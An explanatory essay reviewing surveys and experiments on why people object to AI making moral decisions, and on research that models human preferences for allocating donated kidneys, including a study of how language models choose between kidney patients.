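The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They came from a panel whose members are invited at random, so the sample is more reliable than one of online volunteers. The researchers asked separately about benefit and concern, which is different from asking whether a use is right.

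| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Concerned by it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |

Using AI to assess the risk of cancer from a scan was also popular, and 86 per cent saw it as beneficial. But 64 per cent worried that professionals would rely on it too much instead of using their own judgement. For AI in welfare decisions, 60 per cent had the same worry, and 60 per cent feared that the system would not account for individual differences. Only 18 per cent had heard of this use before the survey, so most were giving a first impression.

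The researchers also told survey respondents that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI reached a decision, and asked how they would trade explanation against accuracy. Accuracy was more important to 8 per cent, while 62 per cent said an explanation should always accompany a decision. In separate polling, Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that 46 per cent thought public support should count for more than finances in judging AI tools, and 18 per cent thought the reverse. This does not show how people would weigh public support against accuracy.

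Patients seem more favourable to AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Of these, 57.6 per cent had a generally positive view of AI in health care, and 71.4 per cent preferred a hospital or clinic that uses it. Neither question involved a hard moral choice, such as who should be treated first.

### The people a decision is about

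National averages mostly reflect the views of people whom a particular tool will never assess. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants. In its British study, about half of the 1,462 participants received Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The researchers described AI programs that would decide claims up to three weeks faster than a public servant but might wrongly refuse more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

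When the AI and the public servant were equally fast and accurate, the average was 45.4, a slight lean towards the human. People were also willing to trade accuracy for speed. On average, the British participants would accept a wrongful refusal rate 5 percentage points higher to get a decision one week sooner, and a representative American sample would accept one 2.4 points higher.

Claimants in both countries were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by a modest margin of just under 6 points on the scale. Dong and colleagues also asked non-claimants to answer as a claimant would, and the non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by about 4 points in Britain and 6 in America, even though in Britain they were paid for accurate guesses. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants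 did. An agency that sped up decisions because of a general poll would be relying on people who value speed more than its claimants do.

The British study also casts doubt on appeal procedures as a remedy. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 65 per cent said that a procedure for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. Dong and colleagues told some of their participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed it, but they did not differ significantly from the others in their willingness to let the AI decide. The experiment is probably the better guide to how much an appeal procedure changes people's preferences, because survey respondents can tick "appeals" on a list of safeguards without giving anything up.

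### Does experience make people more accepting?

In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more personal experience of AI rated its uses as more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, so experience accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in overall acceptance. The same pattern held for experience of particular uses, including organisational ones that people may not have chosen.

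This doesn't show that experience causes acceptance. The researchers questioned everyone only once, and people who already approve of AI are more likely to use it. Something else, such as a person's job, could also lead to both. Eriksson and colleagues calculated that the five qualities account for about 44 per cent of the link (experienced people see more benefit, for example), but their calculation assumes the experience came first.

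Mun and colleagues found that people who often used generative AI were more accepting of AI uses, while those who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting.

Trends over time give little support to the idea that people accept AI more as they use it more. According to Rutgers, the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026, while the share confident that AI will act in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, so politics may have influenced attitudes more than use did. In Britain, concern about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44 to 59 per cent between the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys of 2022/23 and 2024, though the two samples differed somewhat.

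People have had very little experience with sensitive uses of AI for researchers to study. The Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues rated their experience of AI sentencing at 1.27 and of AI triage at 1.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, though some may have had more experience than they knew.

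## Why do people object to AI in moral decisions even when it performs well?

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from surveys about why people object to AI. They change one detail in a story, such as whether a doctor or a computer makes the decision, and show each version to a different, randomly chosen group. They have used this method to test whether people object because machines lack a mind, calculate coldly or can't make exceptions, or because of who is using them.

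### A good result doesn't remove the objection

The best-known experiments are in Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They recruited Americans and Canadians online, usually about 120 for each version of a story. Participants read that either a person or a computer would make a decision, then said whether this decision-maker was appropriate, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more permissible.

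| Decision | Result in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | none given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | none given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | four children die, terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants rated the human higher every time. But the parole story somewhat favored the human panel. It mentioned remorse and victims' emotional testimony, and the panel included legal and mental health experts, while the computer was a general-purpose machine for government calculations. Some participants may simply have thought the computer was unqualified.

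In the surgery stories, a boy has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. When the operation succeeded, the computer that had chosen it scored 2.71, slightly below the doctor's score in the separate experiment where the boy died. In another drone experiment, with 459 people, a good result raised the scores of both the officer and the computer but did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

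So people don't object only because they expect a bad result. But the boy's recovery is weak evidence that the computer decides well in general, because it is one case and most patients would survive this operation whoever chose it.

Bigman and Gray therefore ran two further experiments in which they told participants the success rates. In the first, 201 people chose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, only 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was unchanged, 72 per cent chose the computer. In the second, each participant read about only one decision-maker and was told that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. A success rate of 95 per cent did not make the computer significantly more permissible. It scored slightly lower than an average doctor (2.63 against 2.94), though that difference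 could be chance.

Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the objection is hard to overcome. But a success rate of 95 per cent didn't help the doctor either, so people seem to have paid little attention to the figure, whoever it described, when they had nothing to compare it with. The direct choice is more informative. It shows that a large, visible advantage in performance can win over most people, though 28 per cent still preferred a doctor who would get 20 more decisions in every 100 wrong.

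### Does the decision-maker need a mind?

Bigman and Gray attribute the objection to a belief that moral decisions require a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the parole panel 3.88 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20. In both surgery experiments, such ratings could account for so much of the gap in permissibility that no significant gap remained. When the surgery succeeded, only the thinking ratings contributed significantly.

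This calculation can't establish a cause, because nearly all participants thought the human could feel and the computer couldn't. That makes it hard to separate the effect of lacking feelings from the effects of other differences between humans and machines.

A better test is to vary only the decision-maker's mental abilities. Bigman and Gray told 485 people about a human officer who orders a drone strike, describing him as strong or weak at thinking and at feeling. He scored 3.27 when described as a strong thinker and 2.71 when described as a weak one. The corresponding scores for feeling were 3.24 and 2.76. People evidently care about both abilities in a human decision-maker.

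The matching test with a machine was inconclusive. In it, 240 people heard the medical computer introduce itself, either in a flat voice as something without emotions or in an expressive voice as something with them. The expressive version scored 2.43 for permissibility and the flat one 2.29, a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with apparent feelings is unsettling, and that this cancelled out the benefit of seeming to have them. But the expressive version also raised the computer's average score for feeling only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, so participants still didn't think it felt very much.

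### Cold calculation

Bigman and Gray studied only moral decisions, so their experiments can't show that people object to machines more in moral decisions than in other decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels tested this directly in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022). They think people expect an algorithm to maximise, choosing whatever produces the most of some measurable outcome and ignoring everything else. This is acceptable for finding the quickest route home but not for decisions in which people also care about duties, rights or how someone reaches the result.

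In their first two experiments, about 700 people each considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as whom to send advertisements or whether to pay for a prescribed medicine. In the first experiment, participants rated an algorithm 0.83 points higher than an employee, on a five-point scale, for how likely it was to maximise. This gap was about the same for all seven decisions.

In the second experiment, how much people minded depended on the decision. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average likelihood of leaving an insurer that started using an algorithm was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for medicines. Across the seven decisions, people were more likely to leave when they saw more moral content in the decision and when they found maximising less acceptable.

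The size of the stakes might explain this equally well, since losing a medicine is worse than getting an unwanted advertisement. To check, Dietvorst and Bartels asked about 400 people to consider six decisions between two groups, such as whom to greet first in a shop or whom to rescue from a flood. They told participants that a person and an algorithm would perform equally well. On a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm), participants leaned slightly towards the algorithm (4.5) for the decision with the least moral content and towards the person (3.2) for the one with the most. The more moral content participants saw in a decision, the more they preferred the person, even after the researchers accounted for how important participants thought the decision was.

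In the most direct test, 1,605 people read that the insurer would hand the decision about medicines to a new employee or a new algorithm. Half of them also read that the insurer would train the new decision-maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes". The table shows how likely participants were to leave the insurer, from 1 to 5:

| | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
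|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| New algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People objected to maximising even when a human did it. When both decision-makers had to maximise, the gap between them fell from 0.81 to 0.42 points, so the belief that algorithms maximise may explain about half of the gap in this case. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that some of the gap remained because people expect an employee to keep considering other things, regardless of training.

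The story also didn't say whose outcomes the insurer would maximise. Participants could reasonably have suspected that it would maximise its own profit, and objected to that more than to calculation. A hospital that tried to save as many lives as possible might get a milder reaction.

### The freedom to make an exception

People who expect an employee to look beyond a formula may value a human's freedom to depart from a rule more than the human as such. An experiment at a university laboratory in early 2020 tested this with real money. Pairs of students earned money by moving sliders on a screen, and the computer then doubled the earnings of one of them at random. Each pair had a shared sum and no obvious way to divide it. Other participants had proposed rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by results, and the computer had drawn one of these rules.

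Before starting work, and without knowing the rule, each worker could pay 10 euro cents to have either a person or a computer apply it. The person could switch to another rule after seeing what each worker had earned, while the computer would apply the rule as it stood. Of the 60 workers, 55 per cent paid for the person, 18 per cent paid for the computer, and the rest paid for neither.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 58 other workers. The person could still switch rules, but this time would lose their whole €10 payment for doing so. Only 14 per cent of workers now paid for the person, 19 per cent paid for the computer, and 67 per cent didn't pay to choose.

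A person who in practice had to follow the rule had no advantage over a computer. This suggests that people want someone whose judgement can change the result, rather than a human mind for its own sake. If that is also true in benefits offices, an official who can only sign what a tool recommends does little to meet the objection.

The workers may have expected more from human judgement than they got. Only four of the 20 people who could switch rules for free did so, and all four returned to the rule they had originally proposed. They seem to have followed their own principles rather than responding to the particular pair.

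The experiment was small, and students at a technical university may be unusually comfortable with computers. The computer also followed a simple fixed rule. Current AI models can consider the details of a case, so the objection to rigidity may apply less to them if people believe they can do this.

When an AI only advises, the person deciding can still make exceptions. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the boy's operation, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer alone. Most of them wanted the computer to have some part in a moral decision. The question did not specify how good the computer's advice was, so it is unclear whether better advice would have persuaded the 32 who chose the doctor alone.

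### Who uses the tool, and what it is good at

People also judge a tool by the organisation that uses it. Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, had 578 German speakers read six short stories each. In every story, a human, an AI or a simple computer program diagnosed cancer, selected job applicants or checked facts for a newspaper. The researchers varied whether the result was good, whether the decisions were less reliable for people with a migration background, whether the decision came with an explanation, and whether the organisation was near the top or the bottom of a ranking. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use this decision-maker, from 1 to 7.

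With performance held equal, a human scored 1.17 points higher than an AI on average. Being in a top-ranked organisation rather than a low-ranked one raised an AI's score by 0.20 points and a human's by 0.22, so a high ranking doesn't seem to ease a fear specific to AI. Scores did not differ significantly between a self-learning AI and a simple program, or between software with and without a human name.

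Performance mattered much more than the ranking. A bad result lowered an AI's score by 1.12 points and bias lowered it by 0.77, while an explanation raised it by 0.52. Schenk and colleagues consider the effect of the ranking a distortion of moral judgement, since a hospital's prestige shouldn't matter if the diagnosis is equally good. But the stories gave the result for only one patient. A reader might sensibly assume that a leading hospital chooses and checks its software more carefully.

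Bias lowered human decision-makers' scores by 1.74 points, more than twice as much as it lowered an AI's, and a bad result also lowered humans' scores somewhat more. The human's lead was therefore probably widest when both performed well. This suggests that fear of mistakes isn't the main reason people object to AI; if it were, good performance should have narrowed the gap. However, the stories stressed that the software worked without human supervision, which may explain part of the 1.17-point gap.

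"Performing well" can also mean different things. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) described a company choosing between two AI systems. One is very accurate at finding good candidates but favours men over equally skilled women. The other gives men and women equal chances but is less accurate. The 113 British participants in the first experiment learned which system the company had chosen, then rated their feelings towards it from 1 to 7. Anger, contempt and disgust averaged 2.58 when the company chose the more accurate system and 1.74 when it chose the fairer one. Gratitude and similar positive feelings averaged 1.73 and 2.32, respectively. A second experiment, about whom to dismiss, had similar results.

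In a third experiment, with 261 people, the biased system was always right about candidates' skills, while the fair system was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. People condemned choosing the biased system in both cases. They clearly praised choosing the fair system when it was 90 per cent accurate, but at 60 per cent the extra praise was weaker and could have been due to chance. This suggests that people will give up some accuracy for fairness, but approve less if too many of the people hired lack the skills for the job.

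All of these feelings were mild, averaging below 3 on a seven-point scale. The experiments had no human decision-maker for comparison, so they can't explain why people prefer humans. They do show that people can have stronger moral objections to the more accurate of two tools.

### Checking instead of deciding

People view AI more favourably when it checks that others follow a moral rule than when it decides what is right. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that wanted to behave ethically, for instance by avoiding abuses in their factories, and that had either an executive or an AI system check that they did. In four experiments of 259 to 601 people each, participants thought better of the company when the AI did the checking. The difference was small for intentions to buy shoes (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7) and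 larger for opinions of a bank (5.24 against 4.21).

Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of hidden motives. In the bank experiment, participants suspected the AI less than the executive. The researchers then tested this explanation by telling some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. If motives explained the AI's lead, this should have removed it, but the lead stayed at about 0.3 points. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the human more, so the test didn't make suspicion of the two equal. Their explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't confirm it.

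The stories also compared the AI with executives who had a financial reason to overlook problems. An independent human inspector would have been a tougher comparison.

In a fifth experiment, researchers asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 34.5 when the job was to set a company's labour standards and 46.9 when it was to apply existing ones. People were more open to AI applying standards than setting them, but even then they did not prefer it to a human.

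These findings seem to conflict with the slider experiment, in which workers avoided a computer that stuck to a rule. The difference may come from how people expect a human to use the freedom to depart from the rule. The workers could hope that a person would use it to treat them fairly, while the companies' customers had reason to fear that an executive would use it to protect profits.

### What people choose when something is at stake

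In most of these experiments, objecting cost nothing, and the decision affected nobody. The slider experiment was an exception, and most of its workers who paid to choose preferred the human. But a similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Ruled by Robots* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2022), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan had participants earn money through tasks that depended on luck, effort or talent. Pairs of participants then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their joint earnings. More than 60 per cent preferred the algorithm. The researchers gave the human a possible reason to discriminate in some cases, but fear of bias did not explain the preference.

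After learning the result, however, participants rated human decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and on their ideas of fairness. They were satisfied with any division that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, and reacted strongly against divisions that followed none. So even if people tell an agency in advance that they would accept an algorithm, they may still complain about its decisions.

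People who have to make a moral decision may be especially willing to hand it to a machine. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, both of which help prevent deaths among young children. In the first experiment, the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. The mosquito net was the default, but participants could switch to the supplements or hand over the choice. Some could hand it to another participant and the rest to an AI. Participants handed over the choice significantly more often when the alternative was an AI than when it was another participant.

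Hüholt and Szech's explanation is that people wanted to be rid of the responsibility. Participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could hand it the decision, especially if the donation was real. They knew nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, so they could easily believe what suited them. This is nearly the reverse of the objection that machines lack the mind for moral decisions. People's views about what an AI can do may partly depend on what they want it to do for them.

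These experiments suggest that people's stated objections are a poor guide to what they will choose when something is at stake. But people don't reliably choose the machine when the stakes are real, either. Bigman and Gray mention a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people playing economic games preferred to delegate to humans. The 2026 result may differ because AI has improved enormously since then, or because the tasks were different. Even the 2026 experiments used an invented AI or one that the researchers hardly described, so they measured reactions to the idea of AI more than to any current system.

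A person's role in the decision may matter more than whether the stakes are real. Hüholt and Szech's participants were deciding for others, and the children affected had no say in whether an AI made the choice. Hüholt and Szech also describe an earlier study of a fictional decision about layoffs, in which the people affected preferred a human to decide, while those who handed the decision to AI mainly wanted relief from responsibility. An official who is tired of making painful decisions may therefore welcome a tool that the people affected would refuse.

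## Can AI weigh a moral choice as the people concerned would?

People object to AI in moral decisions partly because they believe it will maximise a single outcome. One possible answer is to build a tool that weighs each consideration as the people concerned would. Several research groups have tried this for deciding who should receive a donated kidney.

Roughly 100,000 people in the United States alone were waiting for a kidney when Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argued in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* for an AI tool to help choose who gets one. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. with the news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose among his patients, but he was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

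Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving this surgeon a tool trained on hundreds of his own earlier choices. He would still make the decision, but if the tool predicted he would normally choose someone else, he would have reason to reconsider or, if there was time, consult the hospital's ethics committee.

### Learning weights from choices

The usual method is preference elicitation, which means learning what people value from their choices between described cases. Researchers show people pairs of patients, record which patient they choose, and work out what weight on each feature of a patient would best explain the choices. They infer the weights rather than ask for them because, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much weight each deserves.

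In the simplest version, each patient gets a total, U, which is a weighted sum of their features:

U = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The chance that someone chooses patient A over patient B depends on the difference between the two totals:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. The chance is 50 per cent if the totals are equal, 73 per cent if A is ahead by 1, and 95 per cent if A is ahead by 3. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

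Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) applied this method in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They began by asking 100 online participants to name features that morally ought, and ought not, to affect who gets a kidney. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, had 53, and general health had 44. Having dependents came fourth with 18, so the researchers left it out. More people might have supported it if asked about it directly.

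Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The survey took seven minutes on average.

If a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank has a total of 0, the fitted weights are about −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for the cancer. (The paper reports these results as scores, exp(U), but prints them beside the wrong profiles. The correct matches can be worked out from how the scores multiply.) A 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer has a total of −3.26, and a 70-year-old with neither problem has −2.42. The difference is −0.84, so the model predicts that people would choose the younger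 patient about 30 per cent of the time.

### Putting the weights into a kidney exchange

Suppose a woman needs a kidney and her husband is willing to donate one, but they are incompatible. A sister willing to donate to her brother has the same problem. If the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife, the two pairs can swap. A kidney exchange arranges such swaps among many pairs. Finding the best combination of swaps is too complex for a person, so exchanges in several countries, including the US and the UK, use algorithms. Many exchanges also give some patients priority, using weights set by a committee.

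Freedman and colleagues used the survey weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible that day, then picks the combination of that size whose patients have the highest combined score. If one combination would save three people and another would save two, the three always get their kidneys, whoever they are. This restriction was sensible because the survey had only asked people to choose between single patients, so it provided no evidence on whether two favoured patients should come before three others.

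The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the weights and 20 times without. Both versions found a match for about 62 per cent of pairs. Without the weights, every kind of patient had roughly the same chance. With them, the algorithm matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O. Even though the weights only break ties, they could greatly reduce the chances of a 70-year-old former heavy drinker with type O blood.

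When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results barely changed. This is reassuring if the survey measured the weights imprecisely, but it also means that a narrow public preference can affect patients almost as much as an overwhelming one.

Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not have been representative of the public, and the researchers did not tell them, for instance, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. For real use, the researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part.

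### Combining people who disagree

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into a single set of scores. This hides disagreement, because a computer using them will favour a healthy young patient in every tie, even though some participants sometimes chose differently.

Freedman (2020) tried an alternative in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, using the same survey to estimate how weights vary across people. Each time a new pair joins the simulated exchange, her algorithm draws one set of weights at random from that range and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws favour the patients whom the majority prefers, but occasionally one favours those whom a minority prefers.

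Freedman compared the methods by where each recipient stood in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 (most preferred) to 8. The average rank was typically 3.24 with her method, 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 with no weights. All three methods matched about 62 per cent of patients.

This test favours her method, because it judges the recipients by the same random draws that the algorithm used to choose them. It confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but not that people would be happier with the results. A patient could also miss out on a kidney because of which view the computer happened to draw. Some people might think this fairer than letting the majority win every time, and others might think it arbitrary. Freedman did not ask them. (Whether a majority's values can justify a use of AI at all is a question for the next section.)

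### How people explain their choices

The weighted sum assumes that people give each feature a fixed importance and add everything up. To find out whether they do, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants said which features should count, then thought aloud while choosing which patient in each of three pairs should get a transplant. The descriptions covered the years of life the transplant would add, dependents, obesity, working hours afterwards, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

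Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewer had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis (treatment in which a machine does the kidneys' work). Some ignored small differences. Two thought having children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.

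People also combined the features differently. When a case was hard, some decided by the feature they thought most important, while others gave each patient points. One participant tried to use points but got stuck when the two patients scored the same.

Four people changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients.

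Still, a weighted sum somewhat resembles how people think. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants said that giving each feature a priority weight was closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more, but not by exactly how much. Keswani and colleagues are cautious about these answers because many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

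The participants were lay people from an online recruitment site, not patients or clinicians, which limits what the study can show about "the people concerned". Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which kidney specialists focused on patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. A tool that reasoned like the public might therefore seem wrong to the surgeon using it. Twenty interviews are also too few to show how common a certain rule is, though they can show that people use it.

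### One dependent or two

One participant cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many, because she thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A linear model misrepresents this simple rule because it gives each additional dependent the same weight.

Suppose someone with this rule chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 90 per cent of the time, other things being equal. In a linear model, each dependent adds the same weight to the patient's total, and that weight must be about 2.2 for the model to predict 90 per cent. But a second dependent then also adds 2.2, so the model predicts that she would choose a patient with two dependents over a patient with one 90 per cent of the time. She is actually indifferent between them, so she would choose each 50 per cent of the time. If researchers fit the weight to equal numbers of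 both comparisons, they get about 0.85, and the model wrongly predicts 70 per cent for both.

This mistake can change who gets the kidney. Suppose she settles ties by waiting time. Patient A has two children and has waited one year, and patient B has one child and has waited five. She would choose B. But a model that adds 2.2 points for each dependent and 0.4 for each year of waiting scores A at 4.8 and B at 4.2, so it recommends A.

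This error is easy to fix. If the model records only whether a patient has any dependents, a weighted sum fits her well. But the same fix would make the model wrong for someone who thinks three children count for more than one. The model also can't represent people who count children only when the patient is young, because for them the weight of one feature depends on another. Designers would need to know each person's rule before choosing the form of the model, and they can't always infer that rule from a list of the person's choices.

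Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn such rules in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Their method fits a curve to each feature instead of a single weight, then adds up the results and compares the two patients. A curve can flatten out, jump at a threshold or change shape depending on another feature. For one participant, the step from no dependents to one counted far more than the step from one to two, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

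The new models predicted choices at best slightly better than ordinary linear models. In two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants, the new models were right 90 per cent of the time in both, while the linear models were right 90 and 89 per cent of the time respectively. The linear models' faults therefore seem to change few verdicts on average, but they could still cause mistakes in close cases, where a surgeon would most want help.

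The method's main advantage is that it explains choices better. Cousins and colleagues also simulated decision-makers that followed preset rules, and their method recovered thresholds that were hard to see in the linear models. It was right 89 per cent of the time for these simulated decision-makers, compared with 85 per cent for the linear models. With real people, nobody knows the true rule. A curve that fits someone's choices is a plausible account of their reasoning, but they may have reached those choices in another way.

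### Answers that change

Modelling someone's values also requires those values to stay stable long enough to be measured. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

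On average, the 404 participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and more often when the features conflicted. Even a perfect model of someone's usual answers would be wrong about that often on these pairs. The rate among the public may be higher, because more than 1,400 people started the study and the analysis left out those who failed attention checks or completed fewer than three sessions.

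The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent, depending on the type of model. For the least consistent group, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later ones.

The harder problem is deciding which answer the tool should follow. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or they may have grown tired of the task, which would make their earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

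The interview study describes earlier research in which people's priorities also differed depending on the form of the question. In one version, people chose between two options. In the other, they filled in a value that would make the two options equally good, such as how many extra years of life would make up for having no dependents. If the two methods give different weights for kidney patients, it is unclear which weights a hospital should use.

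### What language models choose

A hospital could skip the surveys and ask a general-purpose language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Gets the Kidney?* by giving models 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human choices. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the full set 60 times.

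Like most people, the models usually favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices matched people's less closely on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, while most people favored those with more. GPT-4o favored patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from the human pattern when age and drinking also differed. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently.

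The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 per cent of human answers went to the less popular patient, while the figure for each model was between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human figure comes from many people and each model's figure comes from one system answering repeatedly, and a single surgeon might be quite consistent too. But hospitals have many surgeons with different views, and if they all consulted the same model, the advice they received could reflect little of that variety.

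People sometimes want to say that neither patient has the stronger claim. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg let participants on their survey website flip a coin instead of choosing. This also helped show which differences people thought were significant. Dickerson and colleagues offered language models a similar option, but the models rarely took it. A firm recommendation could mislead a surgeon into thinking there is a clear answer when many people would see a tie.

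Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models more likely to express indecision, but it didn't fully teach them when people would be undecided.

### Does the reasoning have to match?

The models built by Cousins and colleagues raise the question of whether two tools that nearly always choose the same patient can differ in acceptability because one reasons more like the people concerned.

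One reason to think AI should weigh moral choices as people do is that decisions about who gets a kidney, like those about whether to visit a family, often have no known right answer. Cousins and colleagues argue that people can therefore validate a tool only by understanding and judging how it decides. A tool that reaches the usual verdicts by a different route may also fail on an unusual patient, much as an image classifier failed because it had learned to recognise snow instead of wolves. And a patient who is refused a kidney deserves the real reason. If the tool gave weight to the other patient's second child, a surgeon who thinks it matters whether patients have children, but not how many, can't honestly defend the decision as her own.

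One of the 20 people interviewed about kidney decisions said of AI, "They don't have my thought process," and feared that it would rank the priorities differently. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a tool could earn trust by handling the morally relevant features in a similar way to people.

But other participants in the same study wanted a tool that was less like them. Some worried that they were biased, for instance because being parents led them to favour patients with dependents, and hoped an AI would be more objective. Another said that if a computer weighed the criteria practically and fairly, "I can trust that computer's answer and not feel guilty". This person trusted the computer on the condition that its process was fair, not that it thought as they did. Participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on redistributing earnings reacted similarly.

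A tool that copied the surgeon's reasoning would also copy his mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to predict what he would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. They suggest, for example, giving survey participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. This is a better goal than imitation, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Ignoring the second child might look careless in survey answers, but the participant who did so had thought about it and had a reason.

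A tool that advises one surgeon could follow that surgeon's rules, but a national exchange has to use one procedure for everybody. Even 20 people interviewed disagreed about which features to count and how to combine them, so many patients will reason differently from whatever procedure the exchange chooses. They could still accept it if they can see how it works and think it treats them fairly. Requiring it to match each person's own reasoning would rule out any shared procedure, including one that a human committee applies.

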